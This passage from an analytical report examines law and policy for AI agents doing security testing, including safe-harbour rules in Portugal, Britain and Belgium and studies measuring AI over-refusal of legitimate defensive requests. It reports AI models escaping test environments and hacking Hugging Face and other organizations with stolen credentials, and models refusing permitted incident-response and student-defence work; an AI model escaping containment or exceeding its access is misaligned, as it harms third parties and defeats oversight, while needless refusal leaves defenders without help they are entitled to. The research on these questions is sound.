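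Amazon had argued that the Assistant acted autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, unlike an ordinary browser that fills in an address at checkout. The court was unwilling to extend a largely criminal statute that far, partly because ordinary shoppers might then be guilty of helping Perplexity break in. It stressed that its decision was narrow and left open whether a developer might control an agent closely enough to count as the one gaining access. It also said it was not creating a legal regime for agentic AI.

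MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place in September. The case isn't over. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the appeal concerned only a preliminary order, and that the court never addressed whether Perplexity had acted without authorization.

Nobody in this case was testing security, and the Assistant used the site much as a customer would, but the reasoning could still matter for testing agents. If the person who directs an agent is the one who accesses the target, then someone who points a testing agent at a stranger's online shop is responsible for what it does there. That might reassure developers, but many would be in a weaker position than Perplexity. A testing product that runs on its maker's servers may send requests directly to the target from those servers, and it was central to Perplexity's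 defense that its servers never did this.

### Break-ins by models under test

The lawsuits closest to security testing arose from break-ins that nobody claims to have ordered. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had hacked three other organizations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). The organizations that the models broke into had not agreed to take part in the tests.

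A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court in September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes LASST's position that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The complaint relies on the CDAFA and on a newer California law, in force since January 2026. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the newer law bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

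California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit in November. In the complaint, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

Perplexity's successful argument could work against OpenAI. In the shopping case, a customer had sent the agent to Amazon, so the court could treat the customer as the one who accessed the site. No outside customer sent the agent to Hugging Face, so if the agent is only a tool, its user would most obviously be the company running the test.

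OpenAI has a better argument about what it knew. The CFAA requires intentional access, and the CDAFA requires a person to act knowingly. Showing that a break-in was foreseeable does not prove that OpenAI knowingly caused it, and although the new California law removes one defense, the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. Some legal experts told the Associated Press that a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden because the attacks were autonomous and there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack other networks. But Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked.

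As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether a security test by an AI agent was authorized. The Perplexity decision comes closest, but it concerned shopping and did not settle the question of authorization.

### What settled each dispute

| Case | Conduct | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Buren | Database search for money, with a valid login | No federal crime | The data was open to that user; purpose did not matter |
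| hiQ | Automated copying of public pages | Not "without authorization" | The pages were open to everyone |
| Moulton | Port scan of a competitor | No damages under the CFAA | The scan did no damage |
| Power Ventures | Messages sent with users' consent | Liable | The site's owner had objected |
| Perplexity | Shopping through an AI agent | Ban lifted | The user, not the developer, accessed the site |
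| Coalfire | Lockpicking at a courthouse | Charges dropped; settlement | None, as no court ruled on permission |

Courts decided more of these disputes on some form of permission than on anything else. Moulton's case was decided on the effect of his actions. The Supreme Court rejected purpose as the test, so a tester's purpose now matters mainly because the Justice Department has promised not to prosecute good-faith security research.

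Technique still matters somewhat, because it affects how likely a person is to need permission they don't have. Reading a public page's headers rarely bypasses an access restriction, while extracting database records by injection nearly always does, unless the owner has agreed to it. A developer who cannot check permission could therefore reasonably restrict unknown users to techniques that seldom require it. On that view, the web-shop rule is a substitute for asking who owns the shop, and it works best for mild techniques.

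Technique is least reliable as a substitute for authorization in the case of port scanning. A port scan doesn't bypass any access control and usually causes no damage, so a developer might permit it alongside header analysis. Moulton's case is a reason for caution, because he won the argument about damage in federal court but still faced state criminal charges.

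## Laws and programme rules that name forbidden techniques

Some rules sort security testing by technique. Portugal exempts researchers from parts of its hacking law if they avoid certain methods, and the British government has proposed protecting those who use only one specified method. Companies and public bodies that invite strangers to test their systems publish their own lists of forbidden techniques. All of these are safe harbours, meaning rules or promises that protect security researchers who meet stated conditions. They are closer to a technique limit on an AI agent than a tester's contract is, because the people who write them don't know who will do the testing.

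### Portugal's excluded methods

Portugal's exemption comes from Decree-Law 125/2025, which also implements a European Union directive on network security. The decree came into force on April 3, 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). It adds Article 8.º-A, "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity", to the country's cybercrime law. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* lists unauthorized access to a computer system and interception of data among the exempted acts.

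Researchers lose the protection of Portugal's revised cybercrime law if they use certain methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists denial of service (overwhelming a system until it stops working), social engineering (deceiving people to get access or information), phishing (doing so with fake messages), and stealing or altering data. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) adds credential theft and installing malware. Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, which promotes legal protection for researchers.

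Avoiding those methods is not enough. The researcher must also meet several conditions, which an agent's developer could help with to varying degrees:

| Condition | What the researcher must do | What an agent's developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Act only to find weaknesses and improve security | Little, since the purpose is the user's |
| Gain | Seek no economic advantage beyond normal professional pay | Little, for the same reason |
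| Proportion | Do no more than the purpose requires | Limit how far the agent goes after finding a weakness |
| Harm | Avoid disruption, damage, unauthorized copying and breaches of personal data | Block actions likely to cause harm |
| Reporting | Promptly tell the system's owner and the authorities | Have the agent draft the report |
| Deletion | Delete any data within 10 days of the repair | Delete the agent's copies, if someone tells the developer about the repair |

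The condition on gain probably leaves a security firm's salaried employee protected, but protection is less certain for someone who tests a shop uninvited and then asks for a reward. Infosecurity Magazine says reports must go to the system's owner or manager and to the data protection regulator, while Hackread adds Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre.

None of these accounts lists injection or SSRF among the excluded methods. A researcher would therefore have a reasonable claim to protection after sending one harmless database command through the web shop's search box, seeing that it worked and reporting it at once. The claim would fail if the researcher also downloaded the customer list. The web-shop rule treats both cases alike because both are injection.

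Port scanning is not on the list either, but it could still breach the condition on harm. A scan that crashes an old printer disrupts a service, even if the researcher didn't expect it to. Trying default credentials, such as a password printed in a manual, is harder to judge. It isn't obviously credential theft, and a Portuguese court might treat it as an ordinary, proportionate check or as something worse.

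Joana Bernardo, a lawyer at the Portuguese firm VdA, warned about the risks while the change was still a draft. According to the firm's summary of Bernardo's article, the law allows intrusion without punishment as long as the hacker *claims* to be looking for vulnerabilities to disclose responsibly, seeks no economic advantage, acts proportionately and reports. The worry is fair, since a thief can also claim good intentions, but the reporting duty makes a false claim harder to defend afterwards. Someone who broke into a shop's systems in March and told nobody until the police called in June would struggle to pass as a researcher. The duty is less useful against a thief who reports the flaw but keeps a copy of the data, because the owner may never find out.

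### Britain's plan to protect scanning

British law has no such exemption. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime, and security professionals have complained for years that it covers some of their legitimate work. Simon Whittaker, a consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to the door after wrongly linking Whittaker's research to WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack. In a 2020 survey by CyberUp, which campaigns to change the law and so has an interest in the result, 80% of security professionals said they were concerned about being prosecuted for doing their jobs. The figure does not show how many were prosecuted.

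In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence, which would let researchers avoid conviction even if they had done what the Computer Misuse Act forbids. In May 2026 the government announced that the reform would be part of a National Security Bill, as Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports.

People briefed on the plan told the news site The Record that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and would have to do the testing themselves instead of directing others to do it. Officials told The Record's sources that about 300 people held the accreditation,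 roughly 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 working in the sector.

The government's main concern is that criminals could use a broad defence as legal cover. In January 2025 Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, gave the same reason for rejecting earlier amendments, saying they could create a loophole. The Home Office told The Record that the bill would balance legitimate research against national security and that it was still refining the proposal.

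Each part of the plan does make it easier to spot someone falsely claiming to do research. A court can look up an accreditation. It can also check a server's logs to see whether someone carried on after finding a weakness, which is easier than deciding whether an intrusion was proportionate.

Critics object most strongly to the duty to stop. A researcher who must stop at the first sign of a weakness can't confirm that it is real or work out how serious it is, and system owners routinely want proof before they act. NIST warns that vulnerability scanners raise many false alarms, so if researchers could report only what a scanner flagged, owners would have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms, and some would stop reading the reports.

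Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the British government on cyber policy, praised officials for listening to the security community but said the plan was much narrower than researchers had hoped. She also opposed tying protection to jobs or certificates, arguing that this would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Much security research comes from students, hobbyists and people at small firms, who may have no accreditation.

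Scanning is also the activity that least needs new protection. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from outside Britain, and anyone can look up the results. Industry bodies say some British firms send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws.

Industry groups add that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. This evidence is limited, because governments seldom announce that a defence has spoiled their prosecutions, and the American protection is partly a promise by federal prosecutors rather than a defence in the statute. But the British government hasn't pointed to a country where criminals exploited such a defence either, in the statements The Record quotes.

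Much would depend on what the bill means by scanning. Ellis described the plan as covering scans for known vulnerabilities, but ZAP counts SQL injection checks as "active scanning". If the law used the tool-makers' definition, injecting commands could count as scanning. If it covered only surveys like Shodan's, injection would remain a crime even for the 300.

### AI agents under the British plan

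The proposals described to The Record do not account for AI agents, although researchers increasingly use them to find vulnerabilities and run tests. It is unclear whether a researcher who uses an agent meets the requirement to test personally. An accredited researcher who starts an agent in the evening and reads its findings in the morning has arguably used a tool, like a scanner. A prosecutor could reply that the agent chose the targets and the tests, so the researcher directed the work without doing it.

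In the Perplexity case, the American appeals court treated the agent as its user's tool. By that reasoning, an accredited researcher who uses an agent would be doing the testing personally. British courts need not follow the American court, and the defence's nationality test and register of qualified people suggest that the government wants a person to exercise judgment at each step.

The duty to stop would limit agents even more. An agent is useful largely because it can run NIST's loop of successive attacks by itself, and the British plan would require it to stop at the first result. It could still survey many machines and flag those that looked vulnerable, as conventional scanners already do.

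Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 argues that defenders need to run automated scans and agent-led attack exercises "at machine speed" because hostile groups already use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws. Malik told Computer Weekly that making this lawful would require at least a public-interest defence. Rapid7 would benefit commercially from such a law. Speed also adds risk, because an agent can repeat a mistake on many systems before anyone notices, which may be a reason to have a qualified person nearby.

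It is unclear when, or in which bill, Parliament will consider the defence. Morning Star's *Corbyn warns of new Labour threat to freedoms* reports that ministers started to rush a National Security (State Threats) Bill through Parliament in June 2026. The Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026) announced powers that month against organizations that carry out hostile activity for foreign states. Those powers have a different purpose from the promised protection for researchers, so progress on them doesn't show that the defence is advancing.

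### Belgium's test of necessity

Belgium has exempted some uninvited security research since 2023, under rules it revised in 2024. Researchers must not intend to defraud or harm anyone. They may do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify that a vulnerability exists, and they must report it promptly to the organization concerned and to the national cybersecurity authority. They may not publish it without that authority's agreement.

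Belgian researchers may verify a flaw, which the British plan would forbid. Belgium's statute limits testing to what is necessary and proportionate, without the list of banned methods that Portugal's adds. An injected command that returns the database's version number could be necessary to prove a flaw. A second command that returns a thousand customers' names would be unnecessary, because the first already proved the flaw.

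This is a sensible way to judge a person's conduct afterwards, but it gives an agent little guidance beforehand. The agent must decide whether the next request is necessary, which depends on what it has already shown and how much proof the owner will want. Portugal's list at least settles some cases in advance. An agent doesn't need to judge necessity to know that it may not send a phishing email.

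### Rules for invited strangers

Many organizations set their own rules for security testing instead of waiting for the law. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organization tells outsiders how they may test its systems and report what they find. A bug-bounty programme also pays for valid reports. Written rules help both sides because lawmakers, police and system operators find it hard to tell good-faith research from crime, as *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* notes.

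In 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt disclosure policies and published a template for them. The template forbids denial-of-service tests and any other test that impairs access to a system or damages it or its data. It also forbids physical testing, such as following an employee through a locked door, along with social engineering and other non-technical methods. A stranger relying on this template would therefore lack the permission for physical work that the two testers arrested at the Iowa courthouse had under their contract.

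A tester may use exploits only as far as needed to confirm that a vulnerability exists, and not to extract data, keep lasting access or move on to other systems. Once the tester confirms a vulnerability or comes across sensitive data, they must stop the test and notify the agency.

The British plan also has a duty to stop, but it applies earlier than the one in CISA's template. Suppose a scanner suggests that a government website may be open to SQL injection. Under the British plan, the researcher would have to stop there. Under CISA's template, the researcher could send a command to test the suspicion, and would have to stop once it was confirmed. The owner would then know the flaw was real, but only after one successful attack on a live system.

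The ban on moving to other systems would also prevent an agent from carrying out most of the loop that NIST describes. The agent could show that SSRF was possible, for example, but could not explore the internal machines that the forged requests could reach. A client would often expect a hired penetration tester to continue, to find out how far an attacker could get.

The promise in such a policy binds only the organization that makes it. HackerOne offers its customers a standard safe harbour, in which they promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. Woolslayer acknowledges that parties not bound by a programme's policy can still take legal action. A bounty programme run by the web shop's owner, for instance, would not bind the hosting company. Woolslayer argues that national laws are needed to protect researchers in such cases, and Portugal's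 exemption does so for the crimes it covers.

### The dispute over Cathedral's agents

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral and the AI developer Anthropic disagreed publicly over whether a test had followed such rules. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, had run AI agents under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that the agents reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours.

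凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's reporting, gives the fullest account of the two positions. Cathedral reached data including meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and staff discussions of advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the models' weights or the code of its AI systems.

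Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and of not accurately disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

As 凤凰网 reports the dispute, Anthropic's complaint about disclosure concerned the duty to report, and Cathedral's defence concerned proportion. Neither side argued about a forbidden technique. Portugal and CISA attach similar conditions to methods they don't ban, and compliance with such conditions is harder to check than compliance with a list of forbidden techniques. Under CISA's template, a tester who came across salary details would have to stop at once because they are sensitive. Anthropic's own rules determined whether Cathedral had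 to do the same.

Cathedral had an interest in publicising the break-in at a leading AI developer because it sells AI security tools to the US government and to businesses. Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion look small and irregular. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Washington Post's invitation and judged that Cathedral had found a significant problem. His assessment supports the value of the test, but it doesn't prove that the testers kept to the rules.

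A complete record of what the agents did would have settled some of this. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. An organization with weaker monitoring would have had to rely much more on the testers' account.

### Banning some methods or allowing one

| Rule | Banned methods | Main limits on other methods |
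|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Denial of service, social engineering, phishing, credential theft, malware, stealing or altering data | Proportionate and harmless; prompt reporting |
| Belgium | No list in the statute | Necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw; prompt reporting |
| CISA's template | Denial of service and other damaging tests, physical tests, social engineering | Exploits only to confirm a flaw; stop at sensitive data |
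| British plan | Everything except scanning | Stop at the first weakness; accredited British nationals only |

Portugal and CISA ban methods that damage systems and methods that deceive people. Much of what they ban is defined by its effect rather than by the technique used. Denial of service means any action that makes a service unavailable, whether a flood of traffic or one malformed message, and almost any technique can alter data. An agent could therefore use a banned method by accident.

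Rules that describe methods by their effects can cover things an agent does unexpectedly. When the mock helpdesk agent made itself the owner of a ticket, it changed a record, so a ban on altering data would have forbidden it. The British plan would also have ruled it out, since reassigning a ticket isn't scanning.

The web-shop rule bans injection and SSRF by name, unlike the rules from Portugal and CISA. Those rules come with a form of permission, from the state or the system's owner, so their lists of forbidden methods only have to prevent the worst harm. The web-shop rule has to work for users who may have no permission. The British plan is the most similar to it because it allows one mild activity, but it also requires a particular nationality, an accreditation and the researcher's personal involvement.

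A developer who copied Portugal's list into an agent for unidentified users would therefore get the bans without the conditions that make them safe to rely on. The agent would refuse to send phishing emails or take a shop's website offline, but it could still test a stranger's search box for injection and give the result to a user who did not intend to report it.

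## Weighing single requests and counting false refusals

Portugal's law and CISA's template apply to what a researcher has already done. An AI developer has to decide whether to allow a request before anything has happened, usually with little to go on besides its wording. A technique rule decides by the kind of method the user wants. In work done at the AI security company Irregular, Linder and colleagues propose rating each request by how much it would help an attacker and how much it would help a defender. Either approach will turn away some honest users, and researchers have begun to count them.

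### Five ratings for each request

Security experts wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly malicious, with many in between, and rated them on trial scales. Then they looked for requests that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. When they found some, they redefined the scales or added a new one. They stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples, which left five scales.

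| Scale | What it rates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the reply would carry out | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the reply contains | Non-expert to expert with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the reply could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
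| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common |

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much a reply would raise an attacker's chance of success. The chance rises most when the reply supplies most of the work for an attack and that work is beyond the attacker's own ability. Risk is the harm a successful attack would cause. One reply might serve several attacks, so a developer can average over them or assume the worst case.

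The value to defenders depends mainly on benefit and frequency, because a small improvement that thousands of people ask for can be worth more than a large one that hardly anyone needs. Complexity also matters, because an expert-level answer lets a less skilled defender do more.

Linder and colleagues illustrate the contribution scale with four requests about a private Python codebase (a program's source code), each asking for more than the one before.

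| Request | Contribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none | Nothing in it is offensive |
| Find common security weaknesses | Minimal | It points to flaws but doesn't exploit them |
| Find the weaknesses and write exploits for them | Meaningful | It does the main technical work of an attack |
| Do all that, then find targets online and run the exploits against them | Full or near-full | It carries out most of the attack |

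The agent contributes more to a possible attack at every step, but the most important increase comes when the user asks for exploits. A defender can use a list of weaknesses to see what to fix, while an attacker still has to turn those weaknesses into working exploits. When the user also asks for targets, the work is no longer about their own code, and strangers who run similar software become the victims.

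Every request in the series except the syntax check could be about SQL injection, so a ban on injection as a topic would treat a search for flaws the same way as an attack on strangers. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks to have a private codebase searched for flaws such as SQL injection and fixes proposed. The paper describes this as quite common among legitimate users. The web-shop rule would allow the request if "injection" means sending hostile input to a live site, but a classifier that reacted to the word itself might block it.

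None of the scales measures whether the user owns the code. The word "private" comes from the user, and someone who had stolen a company's source code could ask for the same search.

### From ratings to a policy

A developer needs a policy for deciding which requests to refuse based on the ratings. Linder and colleagues give three examples without recommending any of them. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit. It would block a request to review a company's domain name settings and suggest more secure ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought the reply would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful defensive requests.

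The other two policies use all five scales. The table below gives their decisions on four combinations of ratings, all with a meaningful contribution and medium risk.

| Complexity | Benefit | Frequency | Permissive policy | Middle policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | Significant | Quite common | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Apprentice | Significant | Quite uncommon | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
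| Expert | Significant | Quite common | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Expert | Moderate | Quite common | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the middle policy, a request can be refused just because few legitimate users make it. This limits false refusals, since blocking a rare request inconveniences few people, but it is hard on a specialist whose unusual job depends on such requests.

The decisions depend on the quality of the ratings. Linder and colleagues call the framework a synthesis of expert judgment and don't claim that it is an objective measure. Experts mostly agreed about contribution, but their frequency ratings were highly subjective because each expert relied on their own career, so the paper recommends using real data for frequency. Experts also can't read every request sent to a popular model, so the ratings would have to be automated, and an automatic rater would make its own mistakes.

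The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker may be able to split a job into parts that each look harmless. It can also give the same rating to a request for a script and a request to carry out the same actions. This matters especially for testing agents, because only an agent that carries out the actions touches the target. Linder and colleagues suggest adding a scale for this difference.

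### Why the ratings ignore stated intent

The experts ignored what users said about their purpose. In one of the paper's examples, two requests asked for the same actions: search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, download them, and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request that began with an openly malicious introduction but complied with the one that didn't. An attacker could have gotten help just by leaving out the introduction.

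Ignoring stated intent altogether may go too far. A claim of innocence is weak evidence because attackers have good reason to make one, but honest users hardly ever pretend to be criminals. A developer could reasonably disregard reassurances and still refuse a user who admits to planning a theft. This would stop only careless attackers, but it would block almost no honest users.

Irregular's earlier *Navigating Dual-Use* states that any policy will block some legitimate requests and let some harmful ones through. Many safety tests measure only how often harmful requests get through. To measure false refusals, which are legitimate requests that a system blocks, testers need requests from people whose purpose is known.

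### Refusals at a student competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found such requests at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers analyzed 2,390 prompts from the defenders and the replies of three models released in 2024. They counted every refusal as false because the organizers had approved the students' work.

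| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With offensive vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without it | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| About system hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%.

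Surprisingly, models more often refused students who said they had permission. When Campbell and colleagues had these prompts reworded to remove the claims, the refusal rate dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them.

This is better evidence than the simple comparison, because the tasks stayed roughly the same. But the rewording sometimes changed more than the claim. In the published example, a student wanted a program to try default credentials on every web application on a network, to train a team for a competition. The new version mentioned a "challenge" and improving "our skills". The paper also describes the reworded prompts as ones that models had refused. If the researchers reworded only those, some of the drop in refusals could be chance,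 since a model may refuse a question once and answer it on a second try.

The study's method probably overstates the number of refusals. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases. The list included "potentially harmful" and "could be used for", which a helpful explanation of malware might easily contain. When three of the researchers read 200 replies, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program had counted 50%. The sample had a much higher share of refusals than the full set, so it can't be used to correct the overall figure of 12.2%, but the true rate is probably lower. The error may also be larger for prompts about attacks, which would exaggerate the effect of attack-related vocabulary.

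Some of the groups are small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but its rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of the 11 offensive words on the researchers' list. The models refused about 36 of these, so roughly seven in eight refusals involved none of the words. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, is for prompts with both offensive vocabulary and a statement of authorization, and the same arithmetic suggests there were only about ten such prompts. The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could represent 70 refusals out of 160, or 7 out of 16.

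Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A program given only whether a prompt contained offensive words or a statement of authorization did little better than guessing, while one that used a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning did much better. This suggests that the models were responding to more than offensive words, and that an honest user could avoid all such words and still be refused.

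### Measurements on newer models

The models in the competition study are now two years old. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten much newer models on 430 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability. In separate sessions, they asked each model to find the flaw in the code, to trigger it with a minimal input (a proof of concept), and to write an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want.

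They counted every request for analysis as safe and every request for an exploit as risky. Proofs of concept could be either, so three security experts rated how close each one would bring an attacker to a usable attack, on a scale from 1 to 4. The main results count levels 1 and 2 as safe. SSRF can count as safe or risky. It is a typical level 2 if the server returns nothing to the outsider, and a typical level 3 if it returns pages from the internal network. SQL injection with direct access to data is level 4.

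Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through their developers' services, refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused almost nothing.

| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |
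| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

None of these models separated the two levels of risk well, and Opus 4.8 refused the less dangerous requests more often. This was mostly due to the providers' filters, which stopped the request or passed it to another model in 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Saebo and colleagues counted a transfer as a refusal, although the other model might still have answered.

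A refusal policy's score is the share of safe requests it answers plus the share of risky requests it refuses, minus 1. A perfect policy scores 1, and one that answers everything scores 0. A rule that allows all analysis and refuses everything else would answer 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all 703 risky ones, for a score of 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that score, with 0.724.

A rule that anyone can understand did about as well as the best commercial safeguards in the test, which is a point in favor of limiting an agent by class of work. But the rule refuses all 157 lower-risk proofs of concept, which defenders need to confirm that a flaw is real.

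The line between safe and risky is uncertain. Pairs of experts gave a proof of concept the same rating only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Saebo and colleagues also ran each model only once.

For 50 of the tasks, they added an introduction to the request, such as a claim to be testing a client's system with written authorization. Three of the five models they tested changed little. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 53.4% of safe requests without an introduction, and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one, depending on the wording. GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky requests. So the backfiring that Campbell and colleagues found persists in at least one current model, but it isn't a general rule. This part of the test included only 73 safe requests, and the smallest drop for Opus 5.5 amounts to two of them.

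Models can also misjudge what they are testing. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave agents some tasks on harmless dummy websites that looked real from the request, and others on real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all the dummy tasks and none of the real ones. Where the researchers had added vulnerable pages to real sites, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of tasks. Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request rather than on where the agent was acting. An agent could therefore refuse to help an honest tester with a practice site but help someone attack a real one.

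### Refusals during a real attack

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders gave the attack logs to leading commercial models to work out quickly what had happened. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

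Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the case showed there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. His conclusion goes further than the evidence, which strongly supports allowing log analysis but has little bearing on whether strangers should be able to get exploits on request.

Anthropic's own classification supports the narrower point. In a post on its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering malware as benign, and says any blocks on them are likely to be mistakes. Yet in autumn 2026, Anthropic warned users of its general models on a help page that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

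Developers also publish figures from ordinary use, which are harder to interpret. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards, which cover cybersecurity and some other topics, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct and mistaken blocks. In September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, new cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of the improvement came from allowing the new model to look for vulnerabilities, which the old one generally could not do. A developer can reduce false refusals by making its classifier more accurate or by forbidding less, and a single percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

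### Why most blocked users may be honest

Even an accurate classifier can block far more requests from honest users than from attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. The classifier blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest ones. These numbers and all those in the table below are invented.

The classifier stops 95 of the attackers' requests. It also blocks 5% of the 99,900 honest requests, which is 4,995. The attackers' share of all blocked requests is therefore

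95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

The classifier blocks about 53 requests from honest users for every one it blocks from an attacker. Most requests from honest users still get through, but nearly all refusals go to honest users.

| Attackers' share of requests | Honest requests wrongly blocked | Attackers' requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Attackers' share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
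| 1% | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10% | 5% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

People who build systems to detect network intrusions have long known about this problem. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and that the rate they need may be too low to achieve. In the invented example, the classifier could block only about one honest request in a thousand if even half of its blocks were to be correct.

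Test results can hide this. More than half of the requests in the test by Saebo and colleagues were risky. That mix is useful for comparing models, but attackers probably make up a much smaller share of real users. No developer can measure that share exactly, because successful attackers don't identify themselves.

The share of attackers also differs between kinds of request. Few people who ask a model to explain a website's headers are likely to be attackers, while a request to find strangers' servers and run exploits against them is much more suspicious. The same classifier would make better decisions if the developer used it only on the more suspicious kinds of request. The expected-frequency scale partly reflects this difference, but it counts only legitimate users. Linder and colleagues suggest that the ratio of malicious to legitimate use might be more informative.

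### When one prevented attack outweighs many refusals

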